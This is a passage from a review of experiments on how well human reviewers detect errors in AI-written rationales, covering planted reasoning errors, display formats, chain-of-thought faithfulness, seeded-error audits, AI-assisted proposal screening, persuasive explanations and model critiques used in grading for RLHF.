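Each participant saw an image with a short description of a social situation, a step-by-step chain of reasoning and a verdict such as "morally wrong". GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote the chains. It was told to use only what was visible or stated, include every critical step and avoid contradicting itself. The researchers read all 800 clean chains and had the model rewrite any that broke these rules. They judged the chains separately and agreed 96.6% of the time, and most of their disagreements were about whether a step was missing.

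To plant an error, a model picked out a sentence on which the verdict depended. In an invented example, the picture shows a woman leaving a shop with a jacket, and the description states that she hasn't paid. The error-free chain mentions the jacket, repeats that she hasn't paid, adds that taking goods without paying harms the owner, and concludes that she did something wrong. An omission would delete the sentence about the owner and reword the surrounding text to hide the gap. A contradiction would reverse one of the sentences so that it conflicts with an earlier one. A hallucination would add a plausible detail found in neither the picture nor the description, such as a guard running after her.

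A model then checked that each edited chain contained the intended error and no other, and two people reviewed a sample of 120. The results below show how many participants answered "yes" when asked whether they noticed an error. A verdict counts as correct if it matches the benchmark's label, which reflects a consensus of annotators.

| Chain | Reported an error, all participants | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
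|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

With about 200 people per type of chain, each figure in the first column has a margin of error of five to seven points. The experiment therefore can't show whether contradictions are easier to notice than hallucinations, but omissions are clearly harder to notice than either.

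Participants didn't have to point to the error, so not every "yes" on a flawed chain meant they had noticed it. If 15.5% of readers would have said "yes" to any chain, about 60% noticed the planted error when it was a hallucination, 63% when it was a contradiction and 28% when it was an omission.

An omission leaves no false statement to notice, and readers may fill the gap without realising. Park and colleagues concede that some of the deleted steps may have seemed too obvious to mention. If the sentence about the owner is deleted from the jacket chain, a reader who sees no error isn't clearly wrong, since everybody knows why shops object to theft. The rate for omissions may therefore make readers look less careful than they were.

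### Agreement with the verdict

Among people who read flawed chains, those who missed the error agreed with the verdict more than those who reported one (4.08 versus 3.30 on a seven-point scale). They also trusted the response more (3.12 versus 1.99). The ratings from those who missed the error were close to those from people who had read clean chains. This comparison can't show whether noticing an error reduced agreement or disliking the verdict led readers to look for errors.

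The last two columns of the table are better evidence, because the researchers assigned right and wrong verdicts at random. A wrong verdict raised the share of people who reported an error by 17 to 27 percentage points for every kind of chain, including the clean ones. For hallucinations, the calculated d' is 1.78 with right verdicts and 1.39 with wrong ones, a difference within the margin of error. With "no error" counted as acceptance, the criterion *c* rises from −0.86 to 0.08. The verdict mainly changed how willing people were to accept the reasoning, and there is little sign that it changed how well they could tell sound chains from flawed ones.

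This matters most when a rationale supports a correct conclusion with a false reason, like the invented rationale that called lisinopril a beta blocker. About half the readers missed a hallucination when the verdict was right. An assessor who agrees with a model's grade has little reason to keep reading critically. If a project stores the rationale with the grade, it also stores the false statement.

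Some of the 27% who reported an error in a clean chain with a wrong verdict may also have had good reason to. A verdict that follows from true steps should be acceptable, so a reader who rejects the verdict can reasonably suspect that something is wrong with the steps. For ordinary sound rationales, 4% may be a better estimate of how often readers object without cause.

### A confident tone

The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "might" or "definitely". People reported an error in 50.4% of chains with a hedged tone, 47.0% with a neutral tone and 40.5% with a confident one. Agreement and trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people less likely to detect errors.

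However, these percentages for tone average about 46%, while the rates for the three kinds of flawed chain average 58%. Adding the clean chains lowers that second average to 48%, so the tone percentages probably include clean chains. If so, part of the drop may come from fewer false reports of errors in clean chains, which would be an improvement. The regression is ambiguous in the same way, because its baseline is clean chains in a neutral tone. With the usual coding, the coefficient for a confident tone (−0.49, or about 0.6 times the odds of reporting an error) would apply only to clean chains. Park and colleagues do report that the drop was largest for omissions, where it would be harmful. A confident tone evidently makes people report fewer errors, but it is less certain that it makes them worse at distinguishing good reasoning from bad.

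### Which errors are commonest in ordinary chains

Park and colleagues also looked for errors they had not planted in chains by six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.2 classified the errors, and omissions were the most common type for every model, at roughly 56–68%. These are probably percentages of the errors, although the paper describes them as percentages of all the chains, because a separate check found errors of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's chains. Either way, omissions would be the errors that models make most and people notice least, a combination the researchers consider dangerous.

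Their own test of the classifier makes this finding doubtful. With the same instructions, it reported an error in 20% of chains that people had confirmed to be clean. If its false-positive rate was the same in the separate check, a true error rate of about 5% would have been enough to produce the 23%. When a second model rechecked clean chains, most of the disagreements between the two were about subtle omissions, so many of the false positives were probably omissions. Omissions may still be the most common error, but the evidence for this comes from a classifier that is particularly unreliable on omissions.

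The classifier found far more planted omissions when its instructions were more specific. When the researchers asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, as they had asked people, it found 31% of them. With definitions of the three error types, it found 79% and wrongly flagged no more clean chains than before. When they told it to check specifically for a missing premise, it found 90% but flagged half of the clean chains, a problem that also affects models used as critics. Nobody has tested whether definitions would help human reviewers as much, though it would be easy to try.

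### A thousand rationales

How useful a 66% catch rate is depends on how many rationales are flawed. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 rationales, of which 100 contain a hallucination and 900 are sound. At the overall rates in the experiment, they would catch about 66 hallucinations, miss 34 and wrongly flag about 140 sound rationales, so only about a third of their flags would be correct.

In general, if a share *p* of rationales is flawed, reviewers flag a share *D* of these and a share *E* of the sound ones, then the share of flags that are right is

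$$\frac{pD}{pD+(1-p)E}.$$

The table applies this to other cases, all with 1,000 rationales:

| Assumptions | Flawed: caught | Flawed: missed | Sound: wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hallucinations, overall rates | 66 | 34 | 140 | 32% |
| 100 hallucinations, rates for right verdicts | 51 | 49 | 36 | 59% |
| 100 omissions, overall rates | 39 | 61 | 140 | 22% |
| 10 hallucinations, overall rates | 7 | 3 | 153 | 4% |

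In the first case, somebody would have to recheck 206 flagged rationales to find the 66 real errors. The 794 unflagged ones would still include 34 hallucinations, or about 4%, compared with 10% before the review. That is an improvement, but the remaining rationales still shouldn't be described as verified.

If a second reviewer were added, the two made mistakes independently, and a flag from either was enough, they would catch about 89 of the 100 hallucinations but wrongly flag about 257 sound rationales. If both had to flag a rationale, they would catch 44 and wrongly flag 22. A second reviewer would probably help less than this, because some errors fool almost everyone.

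The 66% figure may be too high for ordinary assessment work. Participants had to say whether the reasoning contained an error, so they had a reason to look for one. An assessor grading a document may never ask that question, and would probably catch fewer errors and wrongly flag fewer sound rationales. Participants could also compare each claimed detail with the picture, so the experiment is a reasonable guide to work in which the source is on the screen. It probably overstates the catch rate for false premises that readers can refute only with outside knowledge, such as the claim that Biden had never visited troops in Poland.

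Other conditions could have made the rate too low. The participants were crowdworkers with no particular expertise, and trained reviewers with reference material might do better. Each person read only one chain, so they couldn't learn what a planted error looked like. But they also couldn't get tired or grow used to chains that are almost always sound, as reviewers do in a long session. The errors may also have been unrepresentative, since each flawed chain had a single mistake in a sentence that mattered to the verdict, while models' own mistakes are often subtler or come several at a time.

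### Whether a better layout helps

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a survey of nine experienced users, eight of whom reviewed reasoning traces sometimes or often. According to the paper, however, general users lack established ways of checking these traces because products often hide the steps. Designers have therefore tried to make the steps easier to follow.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (September 2026), Lim, Shin and Hong compared six formats for text written by GPT-5. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and gave them arithmetic, factual or logic problems with the text. Two of the formats were a direct answer and a plain step-by-step chain. A third showed one of five sampled chains, chosen by majority vote, with a score for how well the five agreed. The others set out a plan before the solution, split the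 problem into smaller problems, or applied a reusable template. To test error detection, the researchers planted one wrong calculation or false premise in some of the texts and asked participants to select the faulty step.

| Format | Preferred overall | Sound text wrongly flagged | Planted error located | Willingness to rely on it (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
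| Plain chain | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Majority-vote chain | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| Template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check plain chains better. The difference in locating errors between the plain chain and the plan is too large to be due to chance. The differences in wrongly flagged text are much weaker evidence. Each participant judged one problem in all six formats, so each format had about 50 judgments, split between sound and flawed text. The rates of 7.7% and 20.8% match 2 people out of 26 and 5 out of 24.

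Participants also saw the same problem six times, with errors in only some of the versions. Someone who had just read that a sum came to 42 would easily notice a version in which it came to 52. This may help explain why participants located 95.5% of errors in plain chains, far above the catch rates in Park and colleagues' experiment. An assessor normally has one rationale for each item, so can't make this comparison.

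The paper also reports that people trusted the formats they preferred but were unwilling to verify them. Participants rated whether they would check the reasoning before using it, but the main results omit those ratings. The main results do include willingness to rely on the text, which was highest for the plain chain. Participants' opinions were sometimes accurate. They most often chose the plain chain as the format that made errors easy to detect, and they did find the most errors in it.

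*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment on chains rewritten for the reader. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, solved school arithmetic problems in self-contained steps, each stating its goal, its premises and a partial result. Readers could click on a step to highlight the earlier steps it depended on. If they found a mistake, they could correct that step and have the model redo the rest. The analysis covered 80 people, of whom 37 saw this version and 43 saw ordinary chains. Everyone judged four answers, two right and two wrong.

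| | Rewritten chains | Ordinary chains |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who recognised at least one wrong answer | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |
| Wrong answers corrected, among those people | 36% | 60% |

The rewritten chains scored significantly higher for usefulness and ease of use, but people were no better at judging the answers. Accuracy and successful corrections were higher with the ordinary chains, but not significantly so. Based on the group sizes for the corrections, 13 of 37 people recognised a wrong answer with the rewritten chains, compared with 24 of 43 with the ordinary ones. Schröppel doesn't test this difference, but a simple comparison just misses significance (p ≈ 0.06), so the rewriting may even have made errors harder to find. Schröppel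 suggests that this may be because the rewritten answers were about three times as long. The errors were also the model's own, so those in one version may have been harder to spot than those in the other.

The best evidence that layout helps people find errors comes from Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They gave 125 people ten solutions each to similar arithmetic problems, with planted errors of nine types. People who saw an ordinary chain detected 73.5% of errors and took 64.7 seconds per question. The detection rate was 80.6% with an interactive version of the chain, 82.5% with a version resembling computer code, and 85.6% with a diagram of the steps, which was also the fastest format at 57.9 seconds. However, the pool had nine flawed solutions for every sound one, so a format that just made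 people more suspicious would also do well. The detection rates therefore need to be read together with how often people flagged sound solutions.

Differences in design could explain the conflicting results. Zhou and colleagues kept the problem and a summary of its numbers next to the solution and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared. Readers could quickly see whether a step used the right number, much as people in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment could see a path crossing a wall when it changed colour. Schröppel's version also let readers trace connections, but gave them far more text to read. Layout can apparently improve detection when it makes comparison quicker, while extra structure may only make people feel better equipped. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment has varied the length of the text and the ease of comparison separately.

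All the errors in Zhou and colleagues' experiment were in arithmetic that most adults can check using only the problem. Giving a hallucinated fact the same colour throughout a rationale wouldn't show that it was false.

### Which step influenced which

A reviewer who finds no error in a chain may assume that it shows how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested part of this assumption. They used chains in which DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's open model Qwen-3 had correctly solved 15 school arithmetic problems. They removed one sentence from each chain and had the model generate a later sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the removed sentence as a cause of the later one. The models always generated the most likely next word, so random variation could not explain the change.

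Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions. Each question highlighted a target sentence and four earlier sentences, only one of which had influenced the target. It also showed how the target would change without that influential sentence. Participants chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and a technical background or experience with AI made no significant difference. Taking the most popular choice on each question raised accuracy only to 40%.

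In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing the earlier sentence that gives the same length made no difference. The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began to consider what to work out first.

A sentence can contain information the model uses and still fail this test if the same information appears elsewhere. In this example, the length of the sprints was also in the original problem, so the model could still find it after the researchers removed the sentence that repeated it. The researchers also tested the effect on the next thing the model wrote, not on its final answer, so removing the "Hmm" sentence may only have changed the order of the steps.

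Results also varied between models. People scored 37.8% on R1's chains and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is below chance. On Qwen-3's chains, they may have chosen sentences with obvious content when the real influence came from filler. The overall figure of 29.0% averages these two quite different scores, and other models could give different results.

Even so, the experiment shows a limit on judging faithfulness by reading, not that people are bad at judging truth. Anyone can check that three sprints of 60 metres make 180 metres without knowing which sentence led the model to write that line. An assessor who only needs to know whether an answer is right can check each factual statement in a rationale the same way. But a reviewer who certifies that a model graded a passage for the reasons it gave is making a causal claim, which needs a test like the one with the page title in the first section's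 drug example.

### Measuring a review team with seeded errors

A project can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by seeding their normal work with rationales that contain known errors. Published rates can't replace this measurement because they come from different reviewers, material and errors. Lim and colleagues planted errors because natural ones are hard to control across formats, and they checked by hand that each flawed text contained exactly one. A project needs to be equally sure which errors its seeded rationales contain. It also needs a set of rationales that experts have confirmed to be sound, because otherwise a reviewer who flags everything would get a perfect score.

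Reviewers should also mark the sentence they object to. In Park and colleagues' experiment, a reader who said "yes" because of a harmless sentence counted as having caught the planted error. Marking the sentence removes most of these accidental hits.

Planted errors in the verdict should be kept separate from planted errors in the reasons. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a version of this for a model that judges mathematical solutions. One edit deletes the last quarter of the reasoning but keeps the correct final answer, so a judge that rejects the solution must have looked at the reasoning. Another changes only the final answer. A third replaces the correct value with the same wrong number throughout, so that the reasoning agrees with the wrong answer. If the judge accepts solutions with the third edit more often than those with the second, it is rewarding consistency.

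A human team could use similar planted errors. If reviewers catch nearly all the rationales with wrong verdicts but few of those with right verdicts and false reasons, they are probably checking the verdict against their own opinion and skimming the rest. Park and colleagues' results suggest that this would be common, since people reported 78% of hallucinations with wrong verdicts and 51% of those with right verdicts. A team tested only on wrong verdicts would therefore get too high a score.

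Reviewers must not be able to recognise the edits. Deleting the end of a solution leaves a visible break. This doesn't matter much for a model that judges each text separately, but reviewers would soon learn to look for it. Park and colleagues rewrote the neighbouring sentences after removing a step. Some of the rationales confirmed as sound should also contain harmless edits, so that reviewers can't identify an error from unusual phrasing alone.

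With a reasonable number of seeds, the team can also estimate how many real errors it misses. Suppose, in an invented example, that reviewers catch 33 of 50 seeded hallucinations, or 66%. In the rest of their work they flag 40 real hallucinations, which an expert confirms. If real errors are as easy to catch as the seeded ones, the total number is about

$$\frac{40}{0.66}\approx 61,$$

so the reviewers missed about 21. With only 50 seeds, however, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 79%, which puts the number of missed errors between about 11 and 35. With 200 seeds, the range for the catch rate would shrink to about 59–73%.

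The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that seeds and real errors are equally easy to catch. Seeds made from mistakes that experts found in the same model's earlier output should be closer to real errors than invented seeds are, but they can't include mistakes the experts missed. The catch rate also depends on the mix of error types. At Park and colleagues' rates, a set with equal numbers of omissions, contradictions and hallucinations would give 58%, while a set with 60% omissions and 20% of each of the others would give 51%. A team should therefore report the rate for each type separately.

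Seeding can also change the behaviour it measures. Reviewers who know that one rationale in ten is a test may read more carefully. That helps the project while the seeding continues, but the measured rate won't apply to work without seeds. The project also has to remove every seed before it uses the labels, or the planted errors will end up in the data.

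## Screening innovation proposals

Researchers can plant an error in a rationale only if someone knows what a correct one would contain, and nobody may know for years whether an early-stage innovation works. Organisations still have to reject many proposals, often after a quick first reading. A field experiment at MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose, tested how a language model's recommendations and reasons affect that first reading.

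In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) had 228 people screen 48 submissions to Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The screeners used a standard list of criteria to decide whether each submission should advance to the next stage. Some criteria were objective, meaning measurable facts could settle them, and others were subjective. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each submission and named the criteria behind a failure. Each screener was randomly assigned to two of three conditions: no recommendation, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with written reasons.

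The experiment produced 3,002 decisions, about 13 per screener and 63 per solution. Some screeners saw the recommendation without reasons, so the researchers could measure the effect of the reasons.

### Three accounts of one experiment

The conclusions have changed considerably since the first working paper of August 2024. That version reported that screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a solution. On subjective criteria, they followed GPT-4's recommendations 12 percentage points more often when they could read its reasons. On objective criteria, the reasons made no significant difference. The paper recommended AI for standardising objective decisions and described human oversight as indispensable for subjective ones.

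*The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, called the version with reasons "particularly effective" because screeners followed it more often. But none of these figures measured whether the recommendations were good.

The later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), did address decision quality. It concluded that GPT-4's recommendations led to better decisions than unaided screening, with or without reasons. Adding reasons made people follow GPT-4 more but did not further improve their decisions.

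Press reports from August and September 2026 describe another version with less favourable results for rationales. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), an article in the trade publication iStart, quotes the researchers as finding that recommendations alone improve decision quality but narrative explanations do not.

| Version | Effect of reasons on deference | Quality of decisions |
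|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 12 points more adherence on subjective criteria | Not among the main results |
| 2025 | More reliance on GPT-4 | Both AI conditions better than unaided screening; reasons add nothing |
| 2026, as quoted in the press | More compliance, especially with rejections | Bare recommendation better than unaided screening; recommendation with reasons no better |

The last two rows may differ less than they seem. If decisions with reasons were slightly better than unaided ones, a small change in the analysis could make that difference statistically significant. A significant improvement in one condition but not the other also doesn't show that the two conditions differ. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (August 2026), a blog post by a technology firm, claims that adding an explanation removed the improvement, but the sentence Wright quotes doesn't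 establish that.

### What counted as a wrong recommendation

According to Okoone, four human experts set the standard of quality. A screener made a false negative by rejecting a solution the experts thought should advance, and a false positive by passing one they would have rejected. A GPT-4 recommendation was therefore wrong if it disagreed with the panel.

The experts evaluated the solutions in depth, so their view deserves more weight than a quick reading by one person, but it is still an opinion about which ideas looked promising. Lane and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that the quality of creative work can be hard to infer even after somebody has put the idea into practice. This difficulty matters most for their warning that reasons may lead screeners to reject unconventional solutions with high potential, since experts also find unconventional ideas hard to judge.

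The number of solutions is another limit. We can learn a lot from 63 decisions on one solution about how people respond to it and to GPT-4's text about it, but little about other solutions. If GPT-4 had wrongly recommended rejecting six of the 48, every estimate of how its reasons affect good proposals would depend on six texts.

### Agreement with GPT-4, and what it was worth

Okoone reports that screeners who saw no recommendation agreed with GPT-4 on 54% of decisions, compared with roughly 75% in both AI conditions. Okoone also reports that evaluators "accepted" the recommendations 67% of the time overall, but this seems to be an average over all three conditions, which would include people who had no recommendation to accept.

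The same figures help settle a discrepancy in the 2025 version. In the conference abstract, screeners with AI are 19% more likely to align with the recommendations, while in the abstract of the working paper *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, the increase is 19 percentage points. A relative increase of 19% from 54% would give only 64%, but an increase of 19 points gives 73%, much closer to the reported 75%.

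Most of the rise in agreement came from the recommendation itself, as expected from how annotators responded to GPT-4's labels alone. By the formula in the section on annotation, agreement would have risen from 54% to 75% if screeners had copied GPT-4 on about 46% of decisions and judged the rest as before.

Copying can still make decisions better. Suppose, as an invented example, that GPT-4 agrees with the panel on 70 of 100 decisions and an unaided screener on 60, and that the screener is no worse on the cases GPT-4 gets wrong. The two would then agree with each other 54% of the time, as in the experiment. The effect of copying 46% of the recommendations at random would be:

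| | Unaided screener right | Screener right after copying |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 right (70 decisions) | 42 | 55 |
| GPT-4 wrong (30 decisions) | 18 | 10 |
| All 100 decisions | 60 | 65 |

The screener gains 13 correct decisions and loses 8, a net gain of 5. An organisation that withdrew the recommendations to protect independent judgment would lose that gain. But the share of GPT-4's errors that the screener corrects has fallen from 60% to about 33%. The 2025 finding that both AI conditions beat unaided screening is compatible with such a drop.

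### Rejections and acceptances

In the 2024 version, the reasons added 12 points to agreement when GPT-4 recommended failing a solution on subjective grounds. They made no significant difference when it recommended passing a solution or failing it on objective criteria. If a quarter of all recommendations had been subjective fails, the reasons would have raised total agreement by only 3 points, a difference that could easily be lost when both figures are given as "roughly 75%".

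A conference paper with the same year and title, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), also reports that AI help made screeners more likely to fail solutions, especially on subjective criteria. Okoone writes that in the 2026 version, the AI's reasons reduced false positives and "substantially" increased false negatives. Neither Okoone nor Wright gives the size of either change.

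Screeners with reasons therefore passed fewer weak solutions and fewer good ones, which means a stricter criterion but not necessarily better discrimination.

Okoone reports that the researchers attribute the asymmetry to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. Rejecting a proposal also commits the organisation to nothing. There are at least two other possible explanations. A solution has to be acceptable on every criterion to pass, but failing one can be enough for rejection. A short text can therefore make a complete case for rejection, while a short case for passing leaves the reader unsure about the criteria it doesn't mention. Unaided screeners may also have already passed most of the solutions that GPT-4 recommended passing, which would have left little room for agreement on these to rise.

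Whether the shift is harmful depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that reasons lead screeners to reject ten more weak proposals and four more good ones. They make six fewer mistakes overall, so their accuracy rises. But weak proposals that pass a first screening face further review, while good ones that fail it may never be reconsidered. If losing a good proposal does more than two and a half times as much harm as sending on a weak one, the organisation is worse off. Sending on weak proposals also takes up reviewers' time. Lane and colleagues cite research that found venture capital firms spend an average of 118 hours on due diligence for a deal.

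Okoone lists fraud detection, compliance screening and quality control as areas where the researchers think more conservative decisions might be welcome. In fraud detection, however, the cautious decision is often to investigate a case, and investigators can still find that the suspicion was wrong, whereas a rejected applicant may not be reconsidered.

### A coherent story as a shortcut

Lane and colleagues propose that screeners under a heavy mental load treat a coherent narrative as a sign that the recommendation is right, instead of comparing the proposal with each criterion. In the 2025 version, the persuasiveness of GPT-4's texts and their consistency across criteria accounted for the increased agreement.

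Consistent objections across criteria can mislead screeners because they may all follow from one mistake. For example, a model might wrongly treat a blood test that works offline as needing an internet connection, then generate objections that the test isn't feasible in remote clinics, won't reach the poorest patients and can't expand to new regions. A screener who counts these as three separate reasons will be more confident than one objection would justify, even though checking a single sentence of the application would reveal the mistake.

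The evidence for the shortcut is weaker than the evidence that reasons increased agreement. The researchers randomly assigned people to see reasons or not, but the three conditions did not vary how persuasive the reasons were. A persuasive case for rejection is probably easier to write when the proposal is bad, and screeners would reject many bad proposals anyway. To isolate the effect of persuasiveness, researchers would have to write more and less persuasive reasons for the same recommendation.

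When screeners engaged more with a recommendation to fail a solution on objective grounds, as measured by their mouse activity, they overrode it more often, particularly if they were shown GPT-4's reasons. When the grounds were subjective, more engaged screeners tended to agree with the recommendation, particularly if they weren't shown reasons. People can check objective criteria, so the first result fits the idea that explanations help when people can verify them. But as Lane and colleagues note, screeners who already disagreed may have clicked around to find support for an override.

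By 2026, the researchers had reached a firmer view. Wright quotes them as finding that narratives suppress "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a bad recommendation, by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports eye-tracking data consistent with this substitution. When an AI system explained its advice, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they had to decide about. Despite this shift in attention, they accepted about as much advice as before and were no more confident in their decisions.

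The effect of time pressure is also more an assumption than a finding. Lane and colleagues describe rapid screening as demanding, which seems reasonable, but screening was rapid in all three conditions. To show whether haste made screeners defer to GPT-4's reasons, an experiment would have to give some of them more time than others.

### Persuasive explanations of simple predictions

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive the LLM's reasons were. They recruited 320 people online. Half judged whether a person earned more than a certain income, using a table of facts such as age, education and marital status. The other half judged whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right for about 67–69% of the students and 72–76% of the incomes.

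For each task, one group saw only the prediction. The other three also read an explanation by GPT-4o, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length and reading difficulty, and the researchers used only cases where GPT-4o made the same prediction in all three styles. After six practice cases, each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

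Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44). With 80 people per condition across the two tasks, a rough calculation suggests that the experiment could have missed a gain or loss of up to about five percentage points.

Participants followed GPT-4o more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none (p = 0.03). Marusich and colleagues had predicted that reliance would keep rising with persuasiveness, but it seemed to taper off with the extremely persuasive texts. These contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off.

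Since GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, a five-point rise in reliance on both correct and wrong predictions would have increased accuracy by two points. For accuracy to stay the same, reliance on wrong predictions would have had to rise about 2.3 times as much as reliance on correct ones. An analysis the researchers had not planned in advance found a pattern in this direction. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on correct ones, and in some conditions more, so people with explanations seemed worse at telling the two apart. Accuracy may also have risen by too little to detect.

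The extremely persuasive explanations also made people slower, which is surprising if people use persuasive text as a shortcut. The true delay was longer than measured, because the explanation appeared word by word and timing started only when the last word was on the screen. People may have spent the extra time weighing an argument that struck them as overdone. Fewer participants outperformed GPT-4o with either persuasive style (about 23%) than with no explanation or a neutral one (about 31%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

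Explanations did somewhat better in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice based on several kinds of data, where they raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%. The reported p-value of 0.025 is evidently one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.049. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. That difference was not significant, but the confidence interval allows for a fall to about 32%. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people distinguish good advice from bad.

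### How far the two experiments disagree

Lane and Marusich both found that reasons increased reliance on the model, and neither found that reasons made decisions more accurate than a bare recommendation did. Their results differ on how persuasiveness works and how much harm it does.

| | Lane and colleagues | Marusich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Applications for social innovations | A table of facts about one person |
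| Standard for a right decision | Judgment of four experts | Recorded income or grades |
| Participants | 72 people affiliated with MIT Solve, 156 community screeners | 320 people recruited online |
| Decisions per person | About 13 | 20, with feedback after each |
| What was at stake | A competition with up to $1 million in funding | A flat payment of $5 |
| Unaided group | Yes | No |

An application takes much longer to read than a short table, so screeners save more effort by relying on GPT-4's reasons. This may be why persuasiveness was associated with agreement at MIT Solve but did not steadily increase it in the simpler tasks. Persuasiveness also meant different things at MIT Solve and in Marusich and colleagues' study. A persuasive text about a proposal may contain a good point about it, whereas Marusich and colleagues asked GPT-4o to defend the same prediction more forcefully. In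 Park and colleagues' experiment on planted errors, too, a more confident tone hardly changed people's agreement with the verdict.

Feedback may have made Marusich's participants more cautious, since after 20 decisions they had seen GPT-4o fail several times, sometimes with a confident argument. But screeners rarely find out that a proposal they rejected would have succeeded, because the rejection may prevent anyone from trying it.

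Higher stakes don't obviously protect against deference. At MIT Solve, a wrong rejection would mostly hurt the applicant, while the screener would have a written reason to point to. Expertise didn't clearly protect against deference either, since the 2024 version found similar effects in experts and non-experts. But "expert" meant an employee, sponsor or reviewer of MIT Solve, and a financial sponsor may know little about health care. Wright's description of all 228 participants as "experienced evaluators" therefore overstates their experience.

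The model's accuracy could also matter. GPT-4o got about three in ten predictions wrong, so Marusich's participants had many chances to go wrong by following it. At MIT Solve, the gain from recommendations without rationales suggests that GPT-4 matched the panel more often than unaided screeners did, unless the screeners who saw recommendations were good at choosing which ones to follow.

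## Critiques and judges' rationales in grading model output

A grader's mistake can have wider effects than a screener's wrongful rejection of one project, because developers train models on graders' ratings. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then adjust the first model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. If graders overlook a kind of error, the training doesn't discourage it. Researchers at OpenAI have therefore tried showing graders a critique, which is a rationale that only points out an answer's faults.

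### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had people look for faults in summaries that each covered one aspect of a text. In one of their examples, a summary places a story about "king Steve" in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. A reader can confirm the setting from the story's last words, "Minecraft Steve".

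Each question had three summaries: one by the model, one by a person, and one in which the same person had deliberately hidden a flaw. Six people each reviewed one summary, either unaided or with up to eight critiques by the same model. They could adopt a critique with a click and then edit it, but edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. The texts ran to roughly 1,500–2,900 words, and reviewers were told to read only as much as they needed.

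Reviewers with critiques reported about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer. On the model's own summaries, they found something to criticise 78% of the time, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Saunders and colleagues saw that this could simply mean that people had accepted bad critiques of good summaries. They therefore asked the authors of the deliberately flawed summaries to check what the reviewers had written:

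| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms that the author considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The gain in finding hidden flaws is about two and a half times its standard error. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, but reviewers wrote more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones rose by about 70%. Because every summary in the hidden-flaw check contained a real flaw, the check doesn't measure how often reviewers would adopt mistaken criticisms of a sound summary. Any serious criticism of a sound summary would be mistaken, and the model had to write critiques even when a summary was perfect.

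Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The models were also better at classifying a summary as flawed than at describing the flaw, and this gap didn't clearly close in larger models. A grader therefore shouldn't take a lack of serious criticism as a sign that an answer is sound.

### Critiques of code

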